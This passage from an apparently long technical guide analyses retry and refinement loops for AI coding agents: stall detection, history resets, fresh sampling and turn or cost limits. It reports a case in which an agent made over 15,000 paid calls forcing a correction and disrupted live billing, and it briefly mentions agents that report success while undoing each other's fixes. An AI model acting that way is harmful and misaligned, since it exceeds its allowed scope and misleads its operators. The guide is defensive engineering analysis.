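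Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives the general rule for repeated attempts at tasks of mixed difficulty. (This is Wei-Jung Huang, who was not involved in the 2023 self-correction study.) Let $\mu_r$ be the average chance of success among the tasks still unsolved before attempt $r$, and $\mathrm{Var}_r$ the variance of those chances. Then

$$\mu_{r+1} = \mu_r - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r}{1 - \mu_r}$$

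In the example above, the average is 0.20 and the variance is 0.04, so the next average is $0.20 - 0.04/0.80 = 0.15$, as in the table. The average stays constant only if every remaining task is equally hard. Otherwise it falls, even if no task is impossible. For example, if half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, the first attempt solves 50% of them, but the second solves only 18% of the rest.

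Huang applied this reasoning to recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, using GPT-5 on 500 software tasks. Each attempt started afresh without feedback. The agent solved 59.7% of the tasks within one attempt, 66.1% within two, 68.5% within three and 70.0% within four. Among tasks still unsolved, the success rate fell to 16% on the second attempt, 7% on the third and 5% on the fourth. If every task had a 59.7% chance on every attempt, four attempts would have solved 97.4%.

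The split is even sharper for formal proofs. *VERITAS* (2026) tested a method for proving theorems in Lean over three full runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 worked on 69 theorems in the method's second phase and solved 34 in all three runs, 8 in only one or two, and 27 in none. If all 69 had been equally hard, with the same overall success rate, about 6 would have gone unsolved in every run. A single average rate therefore describes these theorems badly, although three runs are too few to show that the model can't solve the 27.

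The same thing happens in other fields. In *RetryRoute* (2026), a study of image editing, retries succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as first attempts, although switching to another model often worked. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examined code repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task.

### Hard tasks or a cluttered prompt

Besides difficulty, failed drafts in the prompt may lower the correction rate by making the next attempt worse, and language models do repeat their own wrong outputs. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) calls this context contamination and builds a model in which errors become more likely after a failed attempt. Its main example is Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts in the same context. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1%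 chance of success, would have solved 98.6%.

The contamination model fits this result almost exactly, but that is weak evidence for it, because the paper calculates the model's extra parameter from the same 81.2%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce this figure. The paper's other examples suggest that differences in task difficulty are the cause. USEagent, which started fresh on each attempt, went from 33.2% with one attempt to 49.5% with five, where independent attempts would have reached about 87%. Earlier failures could not have caused that gap, because they were not in the prompt.

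The remedy for a plateau depends on its cause. The loop with $R = 0.95$ and the loop with unfixable tasks both level off at 80%, so their overall success rates don't show which cause is responsible. In the loop with $R = 0.95$, tasks keep switching between right and wrong answers, so saving good drafts would help. In the loop with unfixable tasks, the same tasks fail in every round, and more turns won't help unless the model gets new information or another model takes over. An unsound validator can also leave a group of tasks stuck by accepting wrong answers to them.

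### Loops that pass through several stages

Some loops have to clear several checks in order. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model a system that produces formally verified programs in four stages:

1. The model writes the code or specification.
2. The result compiles.
3. The system finds loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a program loop repeats and that the proof needs.
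4. A solver proves that the program meets its specification.

In each iteration, the system passes its current stage with probability $\delta$ or tries that stage again. It never goes back to an earlier one. Passing a stage takes $1/\delta$ iterations on average, so the expected total is

$$E[N] = \frac{4}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the average is 8 iterations. It would be a mistake to use 8 as the limit, because many runs take longer than average. A run is unfinished after $n$ iterations if it has had fewer than four successes, which has the probability

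$$P(N > n) = \sum_{j=0}^{3} \binom{n}{j}\,\delta^j (1-\delta)^{n-j}$$

For $\delta = 0.5$ and $n = 8$, this is $93/256$, so a limit of 8 cuts off about 36% of runs. A limit of 12 cuts off about 7%, and a limit of 16 about 1%.

Dantas and colleagues give a simpler formula for the tail, in which the probability that a run is unfinished is multiplied by at most $1-\delta$ with each iteration. The formula is far too optimistic. For $\delta = 0.5$, it gives about a 0.01% chance of needing more than 16 iterations, a hundredth of the true value. The paper also gives the expected number of iterations as $4/\delta - 3$ in one place, which can't be right for this model because a run with $\delta = 1$ would then pass four stages in one iteration.

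To validate the theory, the researchers ran 90,000 simulated trials without a language model, 10,000 at each of nine values of $\delta$. In each trial, a program added four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theory assumes. All 90,000 took about a tenth of a second. Every trial finished, and the averages came very close to $4/\delta$. This agreement shows that the program matches the formula for the average, but it is no evidence that real systems behave this way. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

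Real systems could depart from the model in several ways. A change made to satisfy the solver may stop the code from compiling, which sends the system back a stage. The stages may also differ in difficulty. If three have a 90% chance of success and one has 20%, the expected total is 8.3 iterations, but putting their average of 72.5% into $4/\delta$ gives only 5.5. Finally, every run is guaranteed to finish only if the chance of success is above zero at every stage of every task. If the language model can never find the invariant for one task in five, a fifth of the runs will never finish, however high the turn limit is.

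### Running a pilot

Published rates are a poor substitute for measuring a loop directly. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complex constraints, models received detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of them and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%. Even for one pair of models, the rates depend on which model supplies the solutions and which one answers. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), Llama 3.2's accuracy on 500 arithmetic problems fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when its prompt included worked solutions from Mistral. When Llama supplied the solutions instead, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

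The following procedure builds on Reitich's method of comparing the same tasks before and after a step:

1. Choose at least 200 tasks with the mix of difficulty expected in use, and fix the model, prompt, feedback and history. Score every draft with a trusted check that the loop itself doesn't use, such as hidden tests. If the loop stops on a task, carry its last answer forward to the later rounds.

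2. Run about five rounds. In each, count the answers that stayed right, went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, and stayed wrong. Total scores are not enough. In the 2023 self-correction study, GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that this is compatible with anything from 0 corrections and 8 losses to 9 corrections and 17 losses.

3. Calculate $R$ and $C$ for each round, with a margin of error. Suppose the model loses 6 of 120 right answers and corrects 16 of 80 wrong ones. The estimated plateau is 80%, but the 95% ranges are roughly 2% to 10% for the loss and 13% to 30% for the correction rate. Taking both at their worst gives a plateau of 55%, and taking both at their best gives 93%. If no right answer is lost, that doesn't prove that $R = 1$. Reitich adds half a count to the losses and one to the total, so 0 losses in 50 becomes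 an estimated loss of about 1%.

4. Repeat the calculation for easy, medium and hard tasks. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, rates pooled over all difficulty levels worked well while the mix stayed the same. When the mix changed to a single level, the average prediction error was 7.1 points with pooled rates and 3.8 with separate ones. Surface features may not sort tasks well, and question length told Reitich little about ordinary word problems. Several fresh first attempts at each task give a more direct measure of difficulty.

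5. Predict the later rounds from the first two, on tasks left out of the estimate, and compare the prediction with the outcome. The success rates alone allow a quick check. If the first two gains are $g_1$ and $g_2$, the plateau is roughly $Acc_0 + g_1/(1 - g_2/g_1)$. In the mixed-difficulty example this gives the correct 80%, where the first-round rates alone predicted 100%. For Huang's OpenHands runs it gives 69.9%, slightly too low, because the agent had already reached 70.0% by the fourth attempt. Estimates of this kind tend to be low when difficulty varies widely, since a few hard tasks keep succeeding late.

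6. If the prediction fails, look at which rate changed. A falling $R$ means that later rounds are damaging good answers. If $C$ falls, give the unsolved tasks some fresh starts. If those succeed more often than further revisions, the history is probably part of the problem, and if they do no better, the remaining tasks are probably just hard for the model.

7. Measure again after any change to the model, the feedback or the kind of task. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. After he added material from a second model to the prompt, it broke 100.

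The pilot may also show that the loop should not run at all. In one of Reitich's tests, rates from two sets of problems predicted that an extra step would lower accuracy at every difficulty level on a third set. Skipping that step kept average accuracy at 84.9%, compared with 64.9% when the model always took it.

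## Recognising a stalled loop and restarting it

A pilot estimates how a loop will do across a set of tasks, but the loop must select the next step for each task individually. Once a run stops making progress, more revisions cost money and seldom help. A program can often detect a stall from the drafts, error sizes and lists of failed checks that the loop already produces.

### Signs of a stall

At a fixed point, the model returns the same output round after round. In a cycle, it alternates among a few earlier outputs. Unproductive change is harder to notice, because every draft is new but none comes closer to passing.

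Jiang and colleagues defined exact tests for fixed points and cycles in their September 2026 revision experiment. A failed run ends in a fixed point if its last three drafts are identical. It ends in a cycle if its last drafts form two identical blocks of two, three or four drafts, with at least two different drafts in each block. A run ending in A, B, A, B therefore counts as a cycle, but one ending in A, B, A, C does not, even though A repeats. A program can compare drafts efficiently by storing a hash of each one, a short code that in practice differs whenever the text differs.

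Suppose the earlier shop-bill program has three tests, and a run goes like this:

| Round | Draft | Failing tests | Number failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | rounding, discounts, refunds | 3 |
| 1 | B | discounts, refunds | 2 |
| 2 | C | rounding, refunds | 2 |
| 3 | B | discounts, refunds | 2 |
| 4 | C | rounding, refunds | 2 |

The list of failing tests gives the earliest warning, since the rounding test fails again in round 2 after passing in round 1. Comparing drafts shows a repeat in round 3 and a full cycle in round 4. A cycle can't be identified from the number of failing tests alone. That number hasn't improved since round 1, but the same could happen in a run that keeps replacing old bugs with new ones.

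If the model renamed a variable in every draft, no two drafts would match, but the failing tests would still alternate. For text, the size of the error can also reveal a stalled loop. Among the failures on exact-length tasks, Jiang and colleagues looked for word-count errors that stayed the same from one draft to the next, and for errors that crossed the target at least twice, such as 3, 0, −2, 1.

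These signs can also mislead. A large rewrite may leave the same tests failing for several rounds before it fixes them, and a test that fails at random can look like a bug that keeps coming back. Unless drafts repeat exactly, it is reasonable to step in only after two rounds without a new best result.

The loop should also save its best draft. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that fail after reaching the right code. Saved drafts matter less on some tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' exact-length test, the seven models accessed over the internet failed in 650 runs, and 90.2% of those runs ended on the draft closest to the target length.

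### Two agents undoing each other's fixes

Suppose one agent maintains a shop's web page, another maintains the shop's export to accounting software, and both use the same function to format prices. The page needs "£1,250.00" and the export needs "1250.00". The first agent changes the function to suit the page, which breaks the export test. The second agent changes it back, which breaks the page test. Each agent sees one failing test, fixes it and reports success, so neither seems to have stalled.

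The cycle shows up only in a record that covers both agents, so they need a shared log of drafts and failing tests. They also need a shared turn limit, because if each agent restarts its count whenever it receives the work, the pair can continue forever without either reaching its limit.

In this example, one agent that sees both tests at once can write two functions. If the requirements really conflict, a person has to choose between them. A similar cycle can arise when a reviewing agent keeps rejecting working code over style. Allowing the reviewer to reject code only for breaking a stated requirement should prevent this.

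Groups of agents can also deadlock, with each waiting for another, or fall into a livelock, in which they stay busy without progressing. *TraceFix* (Xia, 2026) used a program called TLC to check the agents' coordination rules for these problems before the agents ran. This cut the rate of deadlock and livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%, but the system still needs to detect the remaining stalls while it runs.

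Agreement between agents is not a reliable sign of progress. In *What are you talking about*, a designer agent and a programmer agent tried to build a small mathematical game, using 12 combinations of seven open models. Text similarity scores for their messages could be misleading about whether the work was succeeding.

A single agent can undo its own work too. In the forum thread *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, staff at the coding-tool company Cursor confirmed from their logs that a model had failed to detect that its edits were already in place. They advised the user to stop the agent and try a different model or a new chat.

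### How often failed runs repeat themselves

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly, depending on the kind of task. The table shows the percentage of failed runs that ended in each way.

| Pattern | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point at the end | 55.4 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| Cycle at the end | 13.6 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
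| Some other repeat | 15.8 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| No repeat | 15.2 | 21.3 | 9.8 |
| Number of failed runs | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |

Weaker models account for most of these failures. On exact-length tasks, 4,622 of the 5,272 came from the 12 models that the researchers ran on their own machines. Those models always chose the most probable next token, which probably made repeats more common than ordinary random sampling would have. During the first four revisions, Qwen3 14B returned an earlier draft 67.1% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

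Repetition also predicted later failure. The researchers measured repetition in the 6,274 exact-length runs that were still unsolved after the fourth revision. They adjusted for the current error, missing words, earlier progress, the model and several other factors. The odds of success in the next four revisions were 0.047 times as high for fully repetitive runs as for runs with no repeats. If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of success, a fully repetitive one would have less than a 5% chance.

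That ratio compares two extremes, so a single repeat is a milder warning. There is also very little evidence for the strongest models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash together had only seven unsolved runs with a repeat at that point.

This finding is an association, because the researchers observed which runs repeated themselves and did not cause the repetition. A task that is too hard for the model could cause both repeated drafts and failure, and the adjustment covers only measured differences. Preventing repeats might therefore leave the success rate unchanged.

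*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* reports that the loop rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, working as a command-line agent, fell from 13.7% to 9.6% when the system summarised the history, and to 8.2% when it adjusted the model's temperature during the run. The two methods had notably different effects on task success.

### Removing the history

Jiang and colleagues then tested directly whether the history was keeping models stuck. They took runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one in two ways. One continuation kept all the earlier drafts and feedback. The other began with a history reset, which left only the task, the current draft and the feedback on it. Everything else was the same, including the number of revisions left.

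This makes the test an intervention. Both continuations start from the same draft, so task difficulty can't explain a consistent difference between them. The table shows the effect of the reset in percentage points.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | GLM-4 9B (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduces the error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
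| A draft repeats later | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| Run succeeds in the end | +10.8 | +5.0 |

The resets usually got the models out of the repetition, but most runs still failed. Llama's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.7%, and GLM's from 3.3% to 8.3%. Even Llama's gain is uncertain. The reset succeeded in 14 cases where the full history failed, and the full history succeeded in five where the reset failed, a difference that falls slightly short of significance at the usual 0.05 level ($p = 0.064$).

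Removing only part of the history had a smaller effect. In a test on 60 GLM runs, the next draft was new 10.0% of the time with the full history, 25.0% with only the last two rounds, 51.7% with only the last round and 66.7% with no history. No condition led to more than three successes.

Resets can also make repetition worse. The researchers repeated the comparison on 868 runs across nine combinations of three models and three other kinds of task. The reset changed the escape rate by −60.6 to +36.0 points. Final success changed by only −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight combinations, and the ninth had 11 runs.

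Part of the harm comes from resets that recreate a failed prompt. If the model's first revision returns the first draft unchanged, a reset leaves the task, the first draft and its feedback, which is exactly the prompt that produced the repeat. This happened in 209 of the resets, and the model returned the same text again in 199 of them. When the researchers later excluded these cases, the effect on escape was positive in seven of the nine combinations. For Qwen3 14B on sentence-length tasks, the effect went from −31.7 to +13.0 points. A loop can avoid this problem by storing a hash of every prompt and not resending one that has already failed, at least not to the same model with the same settings.

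### Stalls in code repair

Code repair shows a similar pattern. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) tested three models on repairing failing Python and Java programs. The first repair produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. By then, the programs that would eventually recover were 46 points ahead of those that wouldn't.

When the prompt contained only criticism of the latest version, about 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed the same for ten attempts. With the full history in the prompt, about 49% did. The full history did not improve the recovery rate, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points on the harder of two sets of competition-style problems, so there is little reason to keep every failed program in the prompt by default.

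A failing program was also 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. A fresh start has a reasonable chance of passing on such a task, so a successful repair is weak evidence that repairing was better than starting again.

How soon a loop stalls depends on the model and the type of error. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models and found that the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved steadily while the other two levelled off early. Models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but had more trouble with errors in the program's logic.

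Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to calculate the best time to restart. They assumed that the effectiveness $E$ of debugging falls exponentially with each attempt $t$:

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $E_0$ is the success rate of the first answer and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness has fallen by $\theta$ percent after

$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta}$$

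attempts, which they round up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda$ is 1.11, so effectiveness falls by half after 0.62 attempts and by 80% after 1.44. The formula therefore suggests a restart after one or two attempts.

The paper tests 18 models from 2025 or earlier on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with six attempts each. The curve fits 14 of them well but fits GPT-4, Code Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems on the first attempt and the rest almost immediately, leaving too few points to fit a curve. An exponential seems least useful for a strong model on easy tasks, where little is left to repair. Even the good fits used at most six points. The paper also reports some of the rates inconsistently, giving $\lambda$ for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B as 0.47 in one place and 0.33 in another.

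Success rates fall whenever the easier tasks leave the pool first, as in the earlier example with unfixable tasks, so a falling curve also doesn't show that the model is getting worse at debugging.

In the restart experiment, nine models had the same six attempts as before, but the system cleared the conversation at the calculated point and began again from the task description. When the restart came after an 80% loss of effectiveness, all nine models improved, by 0.4 to 9.1 points. With the earlier restart, at a 50% loss, seven improved and two solved one fewer problem each. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, going from 72.6% to 82.3% with the earlier restart. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1% and used fewer tokens.

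These results are stronger evidence for fresh starts than for the formula. Adnan and Kuhn calculated the restart times from the same problems they used for the test. They also didn't try restarting every model after, say, its second attempt, which might have worked just as well.

### Repair or a new sample

A fair comparison between repairing a draft and sampling a new one gives both the same amount of compute. Suppose a new sample has a 20% chance of success, and a repair has a 30% chance but takes twice as much compute because the model must also read the old draft and the feedback. Two independent new samples take as much compute as one repair and have a 36% chance of producing at least one success, so sampling again is better in this case.

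*Neural Program Synthesis with a Differentiable Fixer* (2020) used a neural network to propose corrections to short programs that failed the examples they were meant to satisfy. The system with this fixer solved more tasks than one without it that could run the same number of programs. The fixer also skipped any program it had already proposed, so it couldn't get stuck repeating one.

Results for language models were less favourable. Olausson and colleagues' *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* found that, after accounting for the compute used by repair, the gains were often modest and sometimes absent. Pan and colleagues' survey identifies feedback as the weak point, since repair helped substantially only when expert programmers or GPT-4 wrote the feedback. Similarly, in the puzzle experiments with GPT-4, fresh attempts checked by a sound verifier matched or beat detailed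 feedback in several domains.

Repair makes the most sense when a draft is nearly right. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a "near-miss syndrome", in which a program closely resembles a correct one but fails because of a small mistake. Its system, SEIDR, ranks candidate programs and divides its effort between repairing the best ones and generating new ones. On one benchmark, SEIDR beat an early OpenAI code model used without repair. However, Cemri and Pan (2025) note that groups of agents often gain little over drawing several answers and keeping the best.

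For current models, whether to keep revising or start again depends heavily on how well the model revises. GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length requirements in 5.2% of cases on the first draft and 99.6% within nine drafts. Nine independent drafts at the initial rate would succeed in only 38% of cases, so revision was clearly better. Qwen3 14B went from 2.3% to 15.6%, while nine independent drafts at its initial rate would reach 19%. The 19% is optimistic because it assumes every case is equally hard, but the comparison suggests that revising may have gained this model little or nothing over starting again.

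A system can also combine feedback with new samples, and then it is easy to give feedback the credit for gains that come from sampling. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, built a benchmark of written reasoning for forecasts of things such as electricity use and share prices. Their system works in up to three rounds:

1. A search agent looks up relevant events, and a reasoning agent writes down its assumptions, which the search agent checks.
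2. The reasoning agent writes several explanations in parallel, and another agent turns each into a numerical forecast.
3. The system scores each forecast against what actually happened, along with how well it matches its explanation, and picks the best.
4. If the best forecast is no more accurate than a simple one that repeats earlier seasonal values, a verifier writes feedback for the next round.

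Ahamed and colleagues call this a loop that generates, verifies and refines, but each new round of their algorithm is closer to a fresh start than to a revision. The feedback goes into a new set of assumptions, and the reasoning agent writes new explanations based on the results of the check, without revising the previous explanation.

Suppose each round produces four explanations, each with a 30% chance of beating the simple forecast. Even if the feedback has no effect, the chance of at least one success is 76% after one round, 94% after two and 99% after three. Measuring what the feedback adds would require comparing the three rounds with 12 explanations written without feedback and selected in the same way. Ordinary forecasters couldn't copy the selection step, because it uses the actual outcome.

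### The Ralph loop

The "Ralph" loop, Geoffrey Huntley's restart script from 2025, gives a coding agent the same prompt and an empty context on every pass. Lulla and colleagues describe this as a way around the limited amount of text a model can process at once. *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, by Osmani, explains that the user divides the project into many small tasks, which the agent handles one at a time.

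Each pass starts with a history reset but keeps the current draft, because the code stays on disk. As in the reset experiment, if a pass doesn't change the files, the next one starts with the same prompt and the same code, and may fail in the same way.

Notes in the files can prevent this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording which approaches have failed, as well as what is finished and what remains. A note for the shop-bill program might read, "Rounding each item fixes the discount test but breaks the rounding test." The next pass can then avoid that approach without needing every failed draft in the prompt, and a person who takes over can read the note too.

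According to Future AGI's *ralph loop*, Anthropic's official Ralph plugin for Claude Code runs a similar loop inside a single session. Users who want an empty context for each pass should check which version they have.

The method suits work with a clear check. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses a Ralph loop to prepare ordinary software for testing on simulated chips. The agent keeps repairing a build until the program is self-contained, runs without crashing and completes the part to be measured. The system sets aside programs that can't be made self-contained. The essay *the coming loop* reports that unattended loops also work very well for translating code into another language and for making programs faster.

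Coding agents still struggle with long projects that have many connected parts. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 112 projects, each divided into parts that depend on one another. After an agent finishes a part, that part's tests still apply, so the benchmark records any later change that breaks it. The best combination of model and loop completed only a quarter of the projects.

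Agents generally scored higher when an outer loop kept them working after they stopped. Claude Opus 4.7's score in Claude Code rose from 17.0% to 25.0%, and GPT-5.5's in Codex rose from 14.3% to 21.4%. Some of this gain may simply come from the extra work. Agents also broke finished parts under every loop that Li and colleagues examined, so a restarted agent should rerun all the earlier tests, including those for parts it doesn't expect to change.

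### Choosing the next step

The studies described here don't compare another revision, a history reset, a fresh start and human help from the same stalled draft. The following rule fits their results, but its thresholds are a matter of judgement:

1. **Revise again** if the last round reduced the error or the number of failing tests without breaking anything that used to pass. Syntax errors and crashes deserve more patience than errors in logic.
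2. **Reset the history** if a draft repeats or two rounds pass without a new best result, provided that the best draft is nearly right or would be expensive to replace. Continue from that draft. If the reset would recreate a prompt that has already failed, skip it.
3. **Make a fresh start** if the run stalls again after the reset, if the draft takes the wrong approach, or if a new attempt costs little. Keep the old draft in case the new one is worse. If several fresh starts fail, try another model.
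4. **Ask a person** if requirements conflict, if the agent lacks information or permission, or if different attempts keep failing the same check. Hand over the best draft, its failing tests and a list of what the agents have tried.

In the shop-bill run, draft B returns in round 3, so the loop should reset the history and continue from B. The reset gives the model a new prompt, because the history also included draft A when the model first revised B. If the model produces draft C again, the loop should make a fresh start. If the refund test still fails after several fresh starts and a change of model, a person should check whether the test itself is right.

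## Setting the turn limit

Stall rules miss runs in which every draft is a little better than the last but none passes. They also react too late to a run that spends a lot of money in its first few minutes. A limit stops both kinds of run because it depends only on what the run has used. It also ends some runs that would have succeeded, so choosing a limit means weighing those lost successes against the money and time that the other runs would have wasted.

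### Limits on turns, tokens, time and money

Each kind of limit catches a failure that the others can let through:

| Limit on | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | A loop that keeps revising without passing | A single turn that starts hundreds of paid calls |
| Tokens | Growing prompts and very long answers | Paid tools, and commands that hang |
| Time | A command that never finishes | A fast loop that spends heavily within minutes |
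| Money | Expensive models and paid tools | Cheap actions that do damage, such as overwriting records |

In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) recounts a case of an agent with no effective limit, taken from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business, Mandiant. A financial-services company used the agent to reconcile errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about 50,000 dollars.

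That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. A limit of 100 calls would have stopped the agent at about $330, while a one-hour time limit would not have stopped it at all. The count has to include every paid call that a tool or a second agent makes within a turn, or the agent could spend the same money in very few turns.

Churchill recommends checking the budget before each paid call and halting if the call would exceed it. An agent should also stop and alert a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. Preventing all the harm in this case would also have required narrower permissions, because the agent could write directly to live billing databases and disrupted real transactions.

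Spending alerts from a cloud provider come too late to stop a refinement loop. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's activity log records a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. The loop therefore needs to keep its own running total of the cost, calculated from token counts and list prices.

### Why cost grows faster than turns

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent normally sends the whole history again on every turn. If the first prompt has $C_0$ tokens and each turn adds $g$ more, a run of $n$ turns reads this many tokens in total:

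$$nC_0 + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The number of starting tokens the model reads across all turns grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the number of added tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With 10,000 starting tokens and 500 added per turn, the model reads 1.11 million tokens over 50 turns and 3.48 million over 100, about 3.1 times as many.

Prompt caching makes this rereading cheaper. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its stored processing and charges less for that text, often a tenth of the normal price. The table assumes prices of 3 dollars per million new tokens and 0.30 dollars per million cached ones. It leaves out the model's output, whose cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

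| Turns | Tokens read (millions) | Input cost without caching (dollars) | Input cost with caching (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 1.11 | 3.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 10.43 | 1.20 |
| 200 | 11.95 | 35.85 | 3.88 |

Caching cuts the input cost of the 100-turn run by almost 90%, but the run still costs 2.8 times as much as the 50-turn run.

*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) looked for this pattern in 600 published runs of coding agents, which covered two agent programs and two open-weight models. The runs didn't include token counts, so the paper rebuilt each prompt and simulated the cache. In the simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, so charging all of them at full price would overstate the cost by a factor of about 7.1. That factor assumes almost perfect caching. It falls to 4.0 if the cache is 90% efficient and to 1.45 if it is 50% efficient.

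The number of turns alone explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the average size of the tool results explained 4%. Cost rose with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. The 10% of runs with the most turns had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 for the 10% with the fewest. Their median cost was seven times as high, even though their tool results were about half as large.

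As Kumar acknowledges, some link between turns and cost is automatic, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. The collection also left out every run that reached its turn limit, so the most expensive failures are probably missing. And the analysis can't show whether shorter runs would have solved as many tasks.

The usual alternative to a turn limit is to shorten the tool results. Cutting or summarising nearly all of them saved 11% to 19% of the cost, and the median result was only 118 to 286 tokens long. Switching to a cheaper model partway through can raise the cost, because the new model has no cache and must read the entire history at full price. Even a model with a fifth of the stronger model's list price costs more per uncached input token than the stronger model's cached reads. When a stalled run needs another model, starting again is therefore often cheaper than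 handing over a long history.

### Fixed and extended limits

Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, tested how running out of turns affects a coding agent's success. They ran one agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests with hidden tests. They tested it separately with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, none of which is a leading model now.

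The agent first ran with no limit, until it declared itself finished. Gao and Peng then set fixed limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's own turn counts, which for Claude meant 44, 52 and 64 turns. After every tool result, a reminder gave the number of turns left. In a final set of runs, the agent started with a lower limit and got one extension if it used up its turns, without having to ask for it or show progress.

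The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100 and the total cost in dollars.

| Limit | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | Gemini: solved | Gemini: cost | GPT-4.1: solved | GPT-4.1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 585 | 63 | 408 | 62 | 322 |
| 75th percentile | 71 | 447 | 65 | 129 | 57 | 198 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70 | 387 | 64 | 98 | 59 | 174 |
| 50th percentile | 63 | 384 | 52 | 82 | 57 | 163 |
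| 25th, extended to 50th | 64 | 324 | 55 | 78 | 57 | 123 |
| 25th percentile | 60 | 313 | 26 | 51 | 49 | 120 |

A limit at the 75th percentile cut the cost by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT-4.1 and 68% for Gemini. Claude solved four fewer tasks, GPT-4.1 five fewer and Gemini two more. Gao and Peng ran each condition only once, so differences this small could be chance. They suggest that the limit kept Gemini focused, and they repeated one task ten times to check. Gemini solved it eight times with the limit and four times without, but there were still too few runs to rule out chance.

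Gemini's cost fell much more than its number of turns, which dropped by only 28%, because its longest runs had processed huge histories repeatedly. The limit cut its total input from 240 million tokens to 84 million. Input also cost twice as much per token in prompts above 200,000 tokens. Gemini's cost of $129 under the limit exactly matches the lower rate, so no prompt seems to have passed that length.

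The last few successes cost much more than the averages suggest. Without a limit, Claude solved four more tasks for an extra 138 dollars, or about 35 dollars each, compared with an average of 6.30 dollars per success under the limit. Thirty-five dollars may still be less than the cost of paying an engineer to fix the same bug.

Gao and Peng also turned off prompt caching to keep the comparison simple. If 98.6% of Claude's input had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, as in Kumar's simulation, the unrestricted runs would have cost about $90 in total. The limit would have saved about $19 of that, so the four extra successes would have cost about $5 each. With caching, there is much less reason to cut off long runs that might still succeed.

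Runs with extended limits cost 6% to 24% less than runs with fixed limits of the same maximum, and solved from one fewer task to three more. Gao and Peng explain that a fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks, while an extension reserves them for hard ones. This can't be the full explanation, because unused turns cost nothing under a fixed limit, so a task that takes 20 turns costs the same under either rule. Apart from chance, the saving must come from a change in the agent's behaviour. The most likely cause is the reminder of remaining turns, which showed Claude a lower number when it started with 52 turns than when it started with 64.

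### Telling the model how many turns remain

To estimate what the reminders contributed, Gao and Peng re-scored the unrestricted runs, counting a solved task as a failure if the agent had needed more turns than the limit allowed. The table compares these results with those from the runs in which the agent saw a countdown.

| Limit | Claude: no reminder | Claude: reminder | Gemini: no reminder | Gemini: reminder | GPT-4.1: no reminder | GPT-4.1: reminder |
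|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 24 | 60 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 49 |
| 50th percentile | 46 | 63 | 39 | 52 | 40 | 57 |
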